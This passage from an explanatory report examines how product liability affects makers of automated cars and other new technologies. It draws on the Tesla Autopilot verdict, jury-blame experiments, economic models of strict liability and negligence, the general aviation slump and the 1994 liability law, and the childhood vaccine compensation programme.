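The crash is good evidence that one accident can cost a maker far more than the damages it pays. It is weaker evidence that liability law causes the extra loss, since the settlement was tiny compared with GM's investment and a regulator, not a court, took the cars off the road. The losses also fell largely on one company, while Waymo kept running driverless cars in the same city.

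### The Tesla verdict in Florida

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

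McGee settled with the victims' side. Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported, and went to trial. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a warning that blaming the driver may not persuade juries.

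The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot where the crash happened, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control and braking. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce brief, no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

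In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was pending that summer, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Much of the dispute is over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times compensatory damages. The trial judge multiplied the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. The business groups behind the brief say she should have multiplied only Tesla's share.

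| Possible result of the appeal | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| Punitive damages fall to zero | $42.6 million |
| The court overturns the whole verdict | Nothing |

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award and are the hardest part to predict. In 2025 a Florida appeal court refused to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over Autopilot, on facts that were nearly identical according to the brief. That court relied on Tesla's compliance with industry standards and its repeated warnings. A maker pricing its cars could not tell from these two cases whether to expect punitive damages.

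The business groups call such verdicts an "innovation tax" and argue that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving driver assistance out of the car. The trade site Electrek disagrees, arguing that Tesla oversold its system for a decade and that a jury that saw internal evidence finally made the company pay. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiffs also accused Tesla of denying that it had crash data, which their own forensic expert then recovered. On this account, the punitive award was for conduct that Tesla could have avoided without making its cars less safe.

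Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A state bill to limit makers' liability for driver-assistance systems failed in committee in March 2026.

Tesla has settled several other cases since the verdict. One concerned a Model S that ran into a fire engine on a California motorway in 2023 with Autopilot on, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the company settled it in September 2026, before a jury could hear it, and that claims over Tesla's driving systems total up to $14.5 billion. The amount plaintiffs collect can differ greatly from the amount they claim, but a company facing many related suits has to consider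 how each verdict would affect the others.

The verdict is an imperfect test of the five-premise argument. Autopilot needs a driver to watch the road, so the jury divided blame between a careless driver and the company that had sold him the system, and it assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. The case supports the premise that makers pay more per accident much more strongly than it supports the premise that responsibility moves from users to makers.

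### Whom jurors blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign fault when generative AI plays a part in an accident. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The participants divided the fault between the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one.

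The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it. Three participants who had given the same answer about the leaked manuscript now gave different answers.

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
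| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

An absolute measure of the change assumes that the company should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Participant A moved all of the AI's fault to the company, while Participants B and C moved some of it to the user and the victim. By this measure, fault moved to the user or victim in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI.

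The proportional measure rests on a weaker assumption. It removes the AI's 15% and scales up the other shares to total 100%, which gives the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. Participant B's answer matches those figures, so only participant C counts as having shifted blame. By this measure, participants shifted blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%). (Two participants' answers had put all the fault on the AI, which leaves nothing to scale up.) Both measures ignore very small changes.

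These results are evidence against premise 1, that responsibility passes from many users to one maker. If that were simply true, most people would answer like participant A. The 27% is better evidence that some people turn against users and victims once they can no longer blame the machine. The 73% is more useful for estimating what a company would pay, because a company pays for the share of fault that jurors assign to it, whatever their reasons.

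How much the company saves also depends on who takes the blame instead. Shifting fault to the victim usually reduces the award, but shifting it to the user may save the company nothing where joint and several liability makes the company pay the user's share too. Nguyen and colleagues want legislatures to apply that rule to careless deployers and users of generative AI, partly so that victims don't lose money when jurors blame a user who cannot pay.

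Another result from the experiment counts against the idea that juries blame the richest party. The researchers wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss stories so that the company had not contributed to the harm, and 93 of the 106 answers used to check this assigned the company no fault. Explaining joint and several liability to participants, with a calculator that showed what each party would owe, barely changed how many found the company at fault.

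A real jury might behave differently. These participants answered alone, without lawyers, witnesses or an injured person in the room, and nobody told them who could afford to pay. The stories they were given also involved users who had typed instructions into a chatbot or given it a task. An owner reading in the back seat of an automated car has done much less, so there is less reason to blame her.

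Earlier experiments with cars suggest that blame depends heavily on whether a person shared the driving. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) presented cases in which a human and a machine shared the driving and both made errors. People blamed the human more, and the Miami jury also assigned more of the fault to the driver. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin and colleagues, 2021) instead compared automated drivers with human ones, and people blamed the automated drivers more.

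De Freitas and colleagues found in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025) that when a crash was entirely another driver's fault, people still held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver in the same position. The automated car drew their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done to avoid the crash. Marchant and Bazzi fear this reaction from juries, and it would matter for Waymo, whose cars other drivers often hit from behind.

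Such results may arise because jurors expect more care from a corporation than from an individual. Valerie Hans, who has studied how jurors treat businesses, found this expectation in her research but no support for a simple "deep pockets" effect, in which jurors make companies pay because companies are rich. The jurors she studied were also suspicious of injured people who sued. A stricter standard of care can lead to the same bill, but a maker can protect itself by showing that it took great care, which would not help if jurors were only looking for money.

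### One company can repair every car

Concentration also has a large advantage, because a maker can study the recording of one crash and change the software in every car. A human driver who misjudges a cyclist's speed may be more careful afterwards, but the other drivers in the city learn nothing from her crash.

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars covers a million miles a day, and a fault in its software causes one crash per million miles. If the maker needs 30 days to find and correct the fault, the fault causes about 30 crashes and then no more. Human drivers whose mistakes cause crashes at the same rate over the same distance would cause 365 every year. The correlation that worries insurers also makes the fault quick to find, because similar crashes keep happening until somebody notices the pattern.

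Cruise did roughly this when it recalled its 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US, nearly all it had sold there, to add more warnings for inattentive Autopilot drivers. The recall resulted from a federal investigation that began with crashes into parked emergency vehicles. Tesla sent the change to the cars as new software, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. Such a recall costs far less than replacing two million parts.

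When a maker repairs a product after an accident, federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use the repair as proof that the original design was defective. A maker that learns about a fault and leaves it alone gets no such protection, and its knowledge could support a claim for punitive damages. On this view, the extra liability is useful because it falls on the one party able to stop the next accident.

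Large companies can also have stronger reasons than small ones to make their products safer. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* gives an example from 2009, when a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation in CT scans. Such overdoses happened mostly because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly, and the courts cleared the manufacturers. Even so, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to those for other radiation diagnostic technologies. The largest manufacturers were the quickest to introduce scanners with much lower doses. They had the most sales to lose if patients and doctors became afraid of scans, and they could earn back the cost of safety work across more products.

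The CT case shows that concentrated companies can improve safety quickly, but it is weak evidence about the effect of liability, since the manufacturers won in court. The improvement came mainly from bad publicity and worried customers. Those pressures depend on people finding out about accidents, and when a company's own cars record the evidence, outsiders may learn only what it chooses to release. It took the California regulator eleven days to get the full video of the Cruise crash.

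## Whether liability makes products safer or keeps them off the market

A company that expects to pay for accidents can spend money to prevent them or stop selling the product. Makers of CT scanners improved their machines after the radiation overdoses of 2009. Cessna, once the world's largest maker of piston-engined aircraft, stopped building them in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. According to the fourth premise, makers will keep a product off the market even when it is safer than the people it would replace.

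### What decides between the two responses

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a small model of a company that already sells one product and is deciding how hard to work on a new one. Let *b* be the profit from a product before liability, *r* the probability that it injures someone, and *H* what an injury costs the company. With *n* for the new product and *o* for the old one, the company's research effort is

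*(bₙ − bₒ) + (rₒ − rₙ)H*

A rise in *H* increases the company's effort if the new product is less likely to injure people than the old one, because replacing the old product then saves the company money. If the new product is more likely to injure people, the effort falls as *H* rises, and the company gives up when the total reaches zero. The company does not give up on a product with a large enough profit, even if it is more likely to injure people.

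When a machine replaces people, the effect of liability depends on who was paying for their accidents. In an invented example, a self-driving car adds 0.2 to a company's profit and has a 10% chance of injuring someone, while a human driver has a 30% chance. If *H* is the liability for each injury, a taxi company that already pays for its drivers' accidents will put in an effort of 0.2 + 0.2*H*, which rises with liability. A car maker pays nothing for its customers' accidents, so its effort is 0.2 − 0.1*H*. That effort falls to zero once *H* reaches 2, even though the self-driving car is a third as likely as a human driver to injure someone.

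### A model of safety, launch date and price

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models the problem over time, with one company that can develop a self-driving car while other firms sell ordinary cars at cost.

1. The company spends money on research, which builds up a stock of safety, *S*. The stock starts at zero and shrinks by 7% a year unless the company keeps spending.
2. As *S* grows, the car's accident rate falls, but each addition to the stock helps less than the one before.
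3. The company launches the car when the keenest buyer would pay enough to cover the cost of building it and the expected liability.
4. From then on, it charges whatever price earns a monopolist the most.
5. When one of its cars has an accident that does damage *D*, the company pays a share *β* of it, whether or not it was careful. Makers of ordinary cars pay nothing for accidents their customers cause.

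The buyer is responsible for the rest of the damage, but she takes only part of it into account, because she has insurance or too little money to pay. This assumption is essential because, if buyers took their whole share into account, moving liability from them to the company would change only the price of the car.

Write *k(y)* for the part of a loss *y* that a buyer takes into account, *αₒ* for the accident rate of an ordinary car, and *g* for the extra enjoyment the keenest buyer gets each year from a self-driving car. The company launches when its car's accident rate has fallen to

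*(g + αₒk(D)) / (βD + k((1 − β)D))*

The numerator is what the most eager buyer gains each year by giving up her ordinary car, and the denominator is what one accident costs her and the company together. Raising *β* increases the denominator, so the car has to be safer before anyone can sell it at a profit.

Dawid and Muehlheusser fit the model to US figures for 2017. An ordinary car has 0.074 accidents a year, each doing $39,200 of damage. It costs $34,800 and lasts 15.6 years on average. The keenest buyer gets extra enjoyment worth about $1,000 a year and takes about $22,000 of a $39,200 loss into account. If the company has no liability, the launch rate is therefore (1,000 + 0.074 × 22,000) / 22,000, or about 0.12 accidents a year.

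| Share of damage the company pays | Accident rate at which it could launch | Compared with an ordinary car |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.120 | About 60% more accidents |
| 29% | 0.090 | About 20% more |
| 100% | 0.067 | About 9% fewer |

Stricter liability reduces a company's research at first and increases it later. Each accident the company prevents saves it more money, which is a reason to do more research. But liability also raises the car's price, delays the launch and reduces sales, so the company has fewer cars on which to earn back the cost of research. The lost sales matter more in the early years, when sales are small or zero. Once the company sells many cars, the savings matter more, and the cars become safer than they would have been without liability. In the calibrated model, the company with no liability has the safest technology for about the first eight years, and the company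 that pays 29% takes 20 years to overtake it.

If the share is above 29%, the company never starts. At 29%, it launches after about seven years, and each of its first cars carries roughly $10,700 of expected liability over its lifetime. Dawid and Muehlheusser find that, among the shares the company would accept, society does best at zero, because the loss from slower sales outweighs the gain from safer cars.

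Under a negligence rule, the company pays for all the damage while its safety stock is below a legal standard, and for none once it reaches the standard. It therefore has a strong reason to reach the standard quickly, and it does more early research than it would with no liability. After that, its only reason to improve is that buyers will pay more for a safer car, so in the long run its cars are no safer than they would be without liability. In the calibration, the faster start makes a well-chosen negligence standard better for society than any share of strict liability. A minimum safety standard set by a regulator has much the same effect.

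### Testing the model's assumptions

The 29% limit depends on the cost of safety research. Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on that cost, so they chose one that would produce a limit between zero and 100%. The company launches under any share if research is cheap enough, and never launches if it is expensive enough. The 29% figure is therefore not an estimate of what real companies could bear.

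The cars are also unlike the machine in the fourth premise. A company with no liability launches a car that has 60% more accidents than an ordinary one, so liability is partly delaying a dangerous car. Even the best negligence standard in the calibration allows an accident rate of about 0.085, or 15% above the ordinary car's. That standard comes out best in the model because some buyers value the car highly and because early sales pay for later safety, but it is hard to imagine a court calling such a rate reasonable care. The model does support the premise in another way, since stricter liability also delays the car becoming as safe as an ordinary one.

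Cars in the model also stay as safe as they were on the day of sale. Real makers can send new software to every car on the road, which makes an early launch less dangerous than it is in the model.

The assumption of a monopoly matters most. A monopolist already sells fewer cars than would be best for society, to keep the price up, and liability makes the shortage worse. If competition pushed the price down to cost, the same formulas would imply that a company with no liability sells too many cars while they are more dangerous than ordinary ones and too few once they are safer. That would justify some extra liability for an immature car but not for a mature one. But a price equal to the cost of making one more car would not cover the research, so it would be unclear who pays for it.

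Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, assume perfect competition and are more optimistic about making companies pay. Under their rule, called manufacturer residual liability, careless operators and victims bear the losses they cause. If both were careful, the maker pays, even if nobody can show a defect. Every maker then has to include the expected cost of accidents in its price, so the cheapest robots also have the right amount of safety, and buyers can choose them without knowing anything about safety. A maker can also charge for each use. If a surgical robot caused an average of $50 of harm per operation that was nobody's fault, a $50 fee would make the hospital take that harm into account each time.

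The rule is less helpful when robots replace people. Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that need no human operator, such as driverless taxis. They also leave out the human worker who competes with the robot and pays for little of the harm he does. Their rule can drive a dangerous robot out of the market without stopping customers from hiring a cheaper and more dangerous person.

Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, again model a monopoly, this time one selling a robot that works alone in some conditions and needs a human operator in others. The company may do too much or too little research whichever mix of negligence and strict liability applies to it and the operator, and no mix is always best. The advantage of negligence in Dawid and Muehlheusser's calibration may therefore not hold for other machines.

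### What companies and inventors did

Surveys and patent records show both responses. In McGuire's 1988 survey of firms, cited by Dawid and Muehlheusser, about a third said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and about a third said it had led them not to introduce new ones. Firms that want lighter liability have a reason to report abandoning products, and we can't tell from the answers whether those products were safer than what people used instead.

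Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared what large US manufacturers in several industries paid for product liability insurance between 1980 and 1984 with what they spent on research. When insurance costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs did more research, but when costs were very high, the relationship reversed. The average relationship was positive and came mainly from research on products rather than manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But this is a correlation, and firms that invent a lot may pay more for insurance because their products are new.

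Galasso and Luo have two studies with better comparisons. The first concerns doctors, who use medical devices but don't make them. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped the damages that patients could win for pain and other non-financial harm. Galasso and Luo found that a cap was associated with 15% fewer patents for medical devices. The fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue, but the number of patents of the highest quality did not change. They attribute the fall to doctors buying fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes, because they had less to fear from lawsuits. This supports the argument that human drivers pay too little, since people who have to pay for their own errors have more reason to buy safer machines.

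The second study is about suppliers. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed and patients sued. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a raw material. DuPont won every case, but doing so took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its revenue from the implants had been only a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

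Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the types of implants involved in the lawsuits. The two groups had grown in parallel before 1990. Implant patents then fell substantially behind, and the gap widened over the next five years. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

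DuPont's case shows why a company may leave a market even when it expects to win in court. It had almost no sales to protect, and better materials would not have stopped patients from suing. A company whose main business is automated taxis has far more to lose by leaving and can reduce its accidents by improving its software. A supplier of one sensor, or a large company for which self-driving cars are a side project, is closer to DuPont's position.

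### Light aircraft

Small private planes are a useful comparison because their pilots cause most of the accidents. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents in general aviation, which covers all civil flying except commercial airlines. But injured people and their families often sued the manufacturer, sometimes over a plane that was decades old.

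Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, describes a study by the manufacturer Beech of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had blamed none of them on a defect in design or manufacture. Beech won most of the resulting lawsuits but spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim, more than $100 million in total.

US general aviation manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992, while their shipments fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The lawsuits were about all the planes already flying, so falling sales raised the liability cost per new plane. That cost was about $1,300 for each plane sold in 1978, whereas $200 million spread over the 928 planes shipped in 1994 would be more than $200,000 each. A maker of driverless cars could face the same problem if its sales fell while its older cars stayed on the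 road.

Before 1985, the supplier Unison Industries was developing an electronic ignition system that would have made engines perform better and need less maintenance. It decided not to sell the system, partly because it feared that lawyers would use the new design as evidence against its old one. This fits the fourth premise well, though the evidence is the company's own testimony and the main benefits were performance and cost rather than safety.

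In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Replacing a part starts a new 18-year period for that part. The law still allows a suit if the manufacturer hid safety information from the regulator, if the injured person was on the ground or was a patient on a medical flight, or if a written warranty lasts longer. Cessna decided within months to build a new factory, Unison began selling its ignition system, and aircraft shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000.

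But liability was probably not the only cause of the slump. GAO's experts also blamed two recessions, the high cost of owning a plane and a loss of interest in flying as a hobby. Opponents of the 1994 law pointed to overproduction in the late 1970s and a tax on luxury goods. *The Rise and Fall of General Aviation* (2000) considers the deregulation of US airlines, which could have reduced demand for private planes by making tickets cheaper. Critics also noted that Cessna and Beech were still making money from business jets and had chosen the more profitable product. Rodriguez, a pilot who supports the law, replies that professional pilots fly those jets and have fewer accidents, so the companies could have chosen jets because of liability.

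Sales recovered but never came near the 1978 level, and the average price of a new piston-engined plane rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. By one industry estimate, lawsuits had added $70,000 to $100,000 to the price of each plane. If so, the price should have fallen when many of those lawsuits ended. The factory decisions are good evidence that liability kept some planes off the market, but they don't show how much of the slump it caused.

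The law also made it possible to study how liability affects users. When a plane turned 18, its owner lost the right to sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer had designed the plane long before. Any sudden change in accidents at that age should therefore come from owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used records from 1982 to 2003 and found that losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 11%. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok gives the figure from the published version as 13.6%.

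The researchers checked the result in several ways. Planes that turned 18 in the years after the law showed almost the same fall as those already older than 18 when it passed. When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. Comparing only 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a fall of about 15%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Part of the improvement came from people flying less. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often, so the right to sue the manufacturer had apparently made them somewhat less careful.

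This matters for cars that need a driver's attention, such as the Tesla in the Florida case, because drivers who can collect damages from the maker may watch the road less. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do almost nothing to prevent a crash, so moving liability to the maker can't make her careless in the same way. The study also cannot show how liability affects the design of new planes, because manufacturers remained liable for those under the 1994 law.

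### What a delay costs

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay is a forecast by Kalra and Groves of the research institute RAND. *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares letting companies sell self-driving cars to consumers once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with making companies wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Over the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

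The result depends heavily on how cars become safer. Suppose a company can launch a car now that prevents a share *s* of road deaths, and after *T* years of use it will have improved the car enough to prevent a larger share, *z*. Alternatively, it can keep the car off the road for *w* years and then launch the better version straight away. If the cars would drive the same distance each year in both cases, waiting saves lives only if

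*w < T(z − s) / z*

If a car launched now would prevent 50% of deaths at first and 90% after eight years, waiting to launch until it can prevent 90% saves lives if the wait is less than about three and a half years. But if cars improve faster once they are on the road, as Kalra and Groves assume, the wait is at least as long as those eight years and always leads to more deaths. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's calibration, strict liability makes the company launch later and also slows its progress in the early years. Their negligence rule delays the launch too, but it speeds up the research.

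Part of the forecast is out of date. Waymo's cars already far exceed that 10% safety threshold in the cities where they operate, so the question there is no longer whether to allow a car only slightly safer than a human driver. The forecast also assumed consumers would buy such cars in large numbers, whereas Waymo runs a taxi service in a few places.

This forecast alone does not establish the fifth premise. Kalra and Groves modelled a rule that keeps every self-driving car off the road until it is safe enough, but liability may stop one company and leave another running, as when Waymo carried on after Cruise stopped. Someone would have to show that liability, rather than unfinished technology or a regulator, caused the delay, and that no competitor made up for the missing cars. The harm from a delay also depends on how people travel in the meantime, because a robotaxi that replaces a drunk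 driver saves more lives than one that replaces a bus.

Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that rising liability costs cut sales of new light aircraft by 90%, so owners kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The accident rate still fell over most of that period, from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flight hours, but on their estimate it would have fallen to between 5 and 6 with a younger fleet. If recessions and changing tastes caused half the slump in sales, liability would account for only about half of that difference.

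## Childhood vaccines: limited liability and a compensation fund

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 limited the liability of vaccine makers and created a fund to pay injured people. When Congress barred most lawsuits over old aircraft in 1994, it gave nothing in return to the people who lost the right to sue.

A vaccine resembles a safer machine because it replaces many injuries that nobody pays for with a few that victims can trace to one company. A child who catches whooping cough has no one to sue, so the share of the disease's injuries that lead to payment is zero in the formula for the liability bill. The break-even safety ratio is therefore infinite, which means that a vaccine's maker will owe more than anyone owed for the disease, however safe the vaccine is.

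But a vaccine does not replace human error. If careless drivers pay for too little of the harm they do, the law can charge them more, but it cannot charge the bacteria that cause disease. A car maker can also send new software to every car, while nobody can alter a vaccine dose after it has been injected. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a vaccine before a company can sell it in the United States, and this matters a great deal to the case for limiting liability.

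### The lawsuits over the pertussis vaccine

Most of the trouble concerned the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents alleged that the pertussis part had caused severe neurological illness. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023) report in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry* that between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three DTP makers rose from 4 to 73 and the average amount claimed rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million.

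Vaccine makers paid far less than that. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that the average payment for a vaccine injury between 1980 and 1985 was about $420,000 in 2008 dollars. But it also cites an estimate that the companies spent between $7 and $22 on legal and administrative expenses for every $1 that reached a patient. Even the low end is several times the overhead that Shavell reports for the tort system as a whole.

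The companies also could not tell what the law required of them. State law governed vaccine liability, so there were potentially 51 sets of rules, as the National Academies' *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) pointed out. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch complained in Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) that two verdicts from 1984 rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. Following the policy can't protect a maker from such a verdict.

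By 1986 the country had one maker of polio vaccine, one maker of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR), and two makers of DTP. If one of them had stopped, parents might have had no other source. Liability was only one reason there were so few makers. Kim and colleagues also mention rising production costs and a market that was small compared with that for therapeutic drugs. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*, an article that strongly favours limiting liability, says the number of vaccine makers fell from 26 to 17 between 1967 and 1980, before most of the DTP suits. It fell again to 8 by 1996, years after Congress had acted.

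### How the programme pays claims

The programme opened in October 1988. It offers no-fault compensation, so an injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the vaccine was defective. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The claimant files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims. Her opponent is the government, and Justice Department lawyers represent it.
2. One of eight special masters, judges who hear only these cases, compares her injury with an official table. If the table lists the injury for that vaccine and her symptoms began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause.
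3. If the table does not cover her case, she must prove causation herself, usually with medical records and expert testimony.
4. If she wins, the fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also limited to $250,000.
5. The fund pays her lawyer even if she loses, provided that the claim met a minimal standard.
6. If she rejects the decision, she can sue the maker, though on much narrower grounds than before 1988.

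Aboulenein (2026) reports in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* that the table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. One is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a flu vaccine.

An excise tax on each dose finances the compensation fund. Congress first set the tax at the estimated cost of liability for each vaccine, then adopted a flat rate of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against.

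| Vaccine | Tax from 1988 | Share of 1988 price | Tax at 75 cents per disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP | $4.56 | 41% | $2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus only (DT) | $0.06 | 8% | $1.50 |
| MMR | $4.44 | 19% | $2.25 |
| Oral polio | $0.29 | 3% | $0.75 |

The first taxes kept one useful effect of liability by making vaccines that seemed more dangerous cost more. The tax on DTP was 76 times the tax on DT. Under the flat rate it would be one and a half times as much, so the tax no longer gives buyers or makers much reason to prefer the safer product.

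### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

The Act did not state clearly which lawsuits it still allowed. The U.S. Code (2008) protects a vaccine maker from liability for side effects that "were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The two sides in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* disagreed about what "unavoidable" means. According to the Congressional Research Service (2011), one side read the Act as barring every claim of a design defect, while the other read it as requiring the maker to show in each case that no alternative design would have avoided the injury.

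In 2011 the Supreme Court chose the first reading by six votes to two. According to the ABA Journal's *Vaccine Design Defect Claims in State Courts Are Pre-Empted by Federal Law*, Justice Scalia wrote that if a company made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings, the law treats all remaining side effects as unavoidable, including those caused by the design. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, dissented. Sotomayor gave "unavoidable" its everyday meaning, which would have let a plaintiff sue by pointing to a safer design. Her reading is close to the test that Twerski and Henderson say most states apply to other products.

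The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) treated the Act as a bargain in which vaccine makers fund a compensation scheme and in exchange avoid expensive lawsuits and the occasional disproportionate verdict. It reasoned that taxing makers while leaving their design liability almost unchanged would "hardly coax them back into the market". It added that the Act made federal agencies, rather than juries, responsible for improving vaccine designs.

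A plaintiff can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning. But the law presumes that a warning was proper if the maker followed FDA rules. To overcome that presumption by showing a lack of due care, the plaintiff needs "clear and convincing evidence", according to the text on FindLaw. That is a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. The maker also has no duty to warn patients directly. The ruling removed the design claim, which is the type the injured cyclist would bring against the maker of a self-driving car.

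### Measuring what the lawsuits cost

Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, estimated the cost of liability by comparing the prices of the DTP and DT vaccines. They differ only in the pertussis component, which adds almost nothing to the cost of production but was the subject of the lawsuits. If the gap between the prices grew once the lawsuits began, liability was the likely reason.

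In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT cost 74 cents, and the difference hardly changed until 1982. DTP then became much more expensive. By 1986 the gap had reached $14.58, about 96% of the price of DTP. (Philipson and colleagues, who extended Manning's series, chart these prices in 2008 dollars.)

The gap may include more than the expected cost of lawsuits. By 1986 only two companies still made DTP vaccine, so each could probably charge more than it could have with more competitors. If lawsuits had driven the others out, liability still caused the higher price, but some of the money went to the surviving companies as profit.

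Prices fell again after the programme opened. Excluding the tax, the price of a DTP dose fell 34%, from $11.78 in 1988 to $7.73 in 1995. Prices of the measles, mumps, rubella and MMR vaccines, which had also attracted many lawsuits, fell by 22% to 31%. Philipson and colleagues used the DT and oral polio vaccines as controls because these had attracted fewer lawsuits. The prices of those two rose or stayed level, which makes it less likely that something else was pushing down vaccine prices in general.

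Inflation, rather than any decision by the makers, may explain most of the smaller price falls. US consumer prices rose about 29% between 1988 and 1995, so a price that never changed would have dropped about 22% after inflation. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Merck told a federal advisory commission in 1990 that it had raised the price of MMR from $15.15 to $24.11 since 1986, an increase of about $4.50 excluding the tax. A Merck lawyer explained that the company had never added a separate charge for liability.

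DTP is a much clearer case. Lederle, one of its makers, told the same commission that it had cut the vaccine's price four times, each time because there were fewer lawsuits. New suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. Lederle wanted the programme to continue, so it had a reason to credit the programme for the price cuts, but the prices themselves are on record.

| Lederle's DTP vaccine, per dose | 1986 | 1990 |
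|---|---|---|
| Price charged by Lederle | $11.40 | $5.41 |
| Excise tax | none | $4.56 |
| Total | $11.40 | $9.97 |

Lederle's own price fell by 52%, but the total price, including tax, fell by only 13%, because the tax offset about three-quarters of the reduction. Most of the cost of liability had therefore moved from the maker's price to the fund, which buyers paid for through the tax. Reason puts the fund's current surplus at more than $4 billion, so the taxes have collected far more than the claims required, and a lower tax might have saved buyers more.

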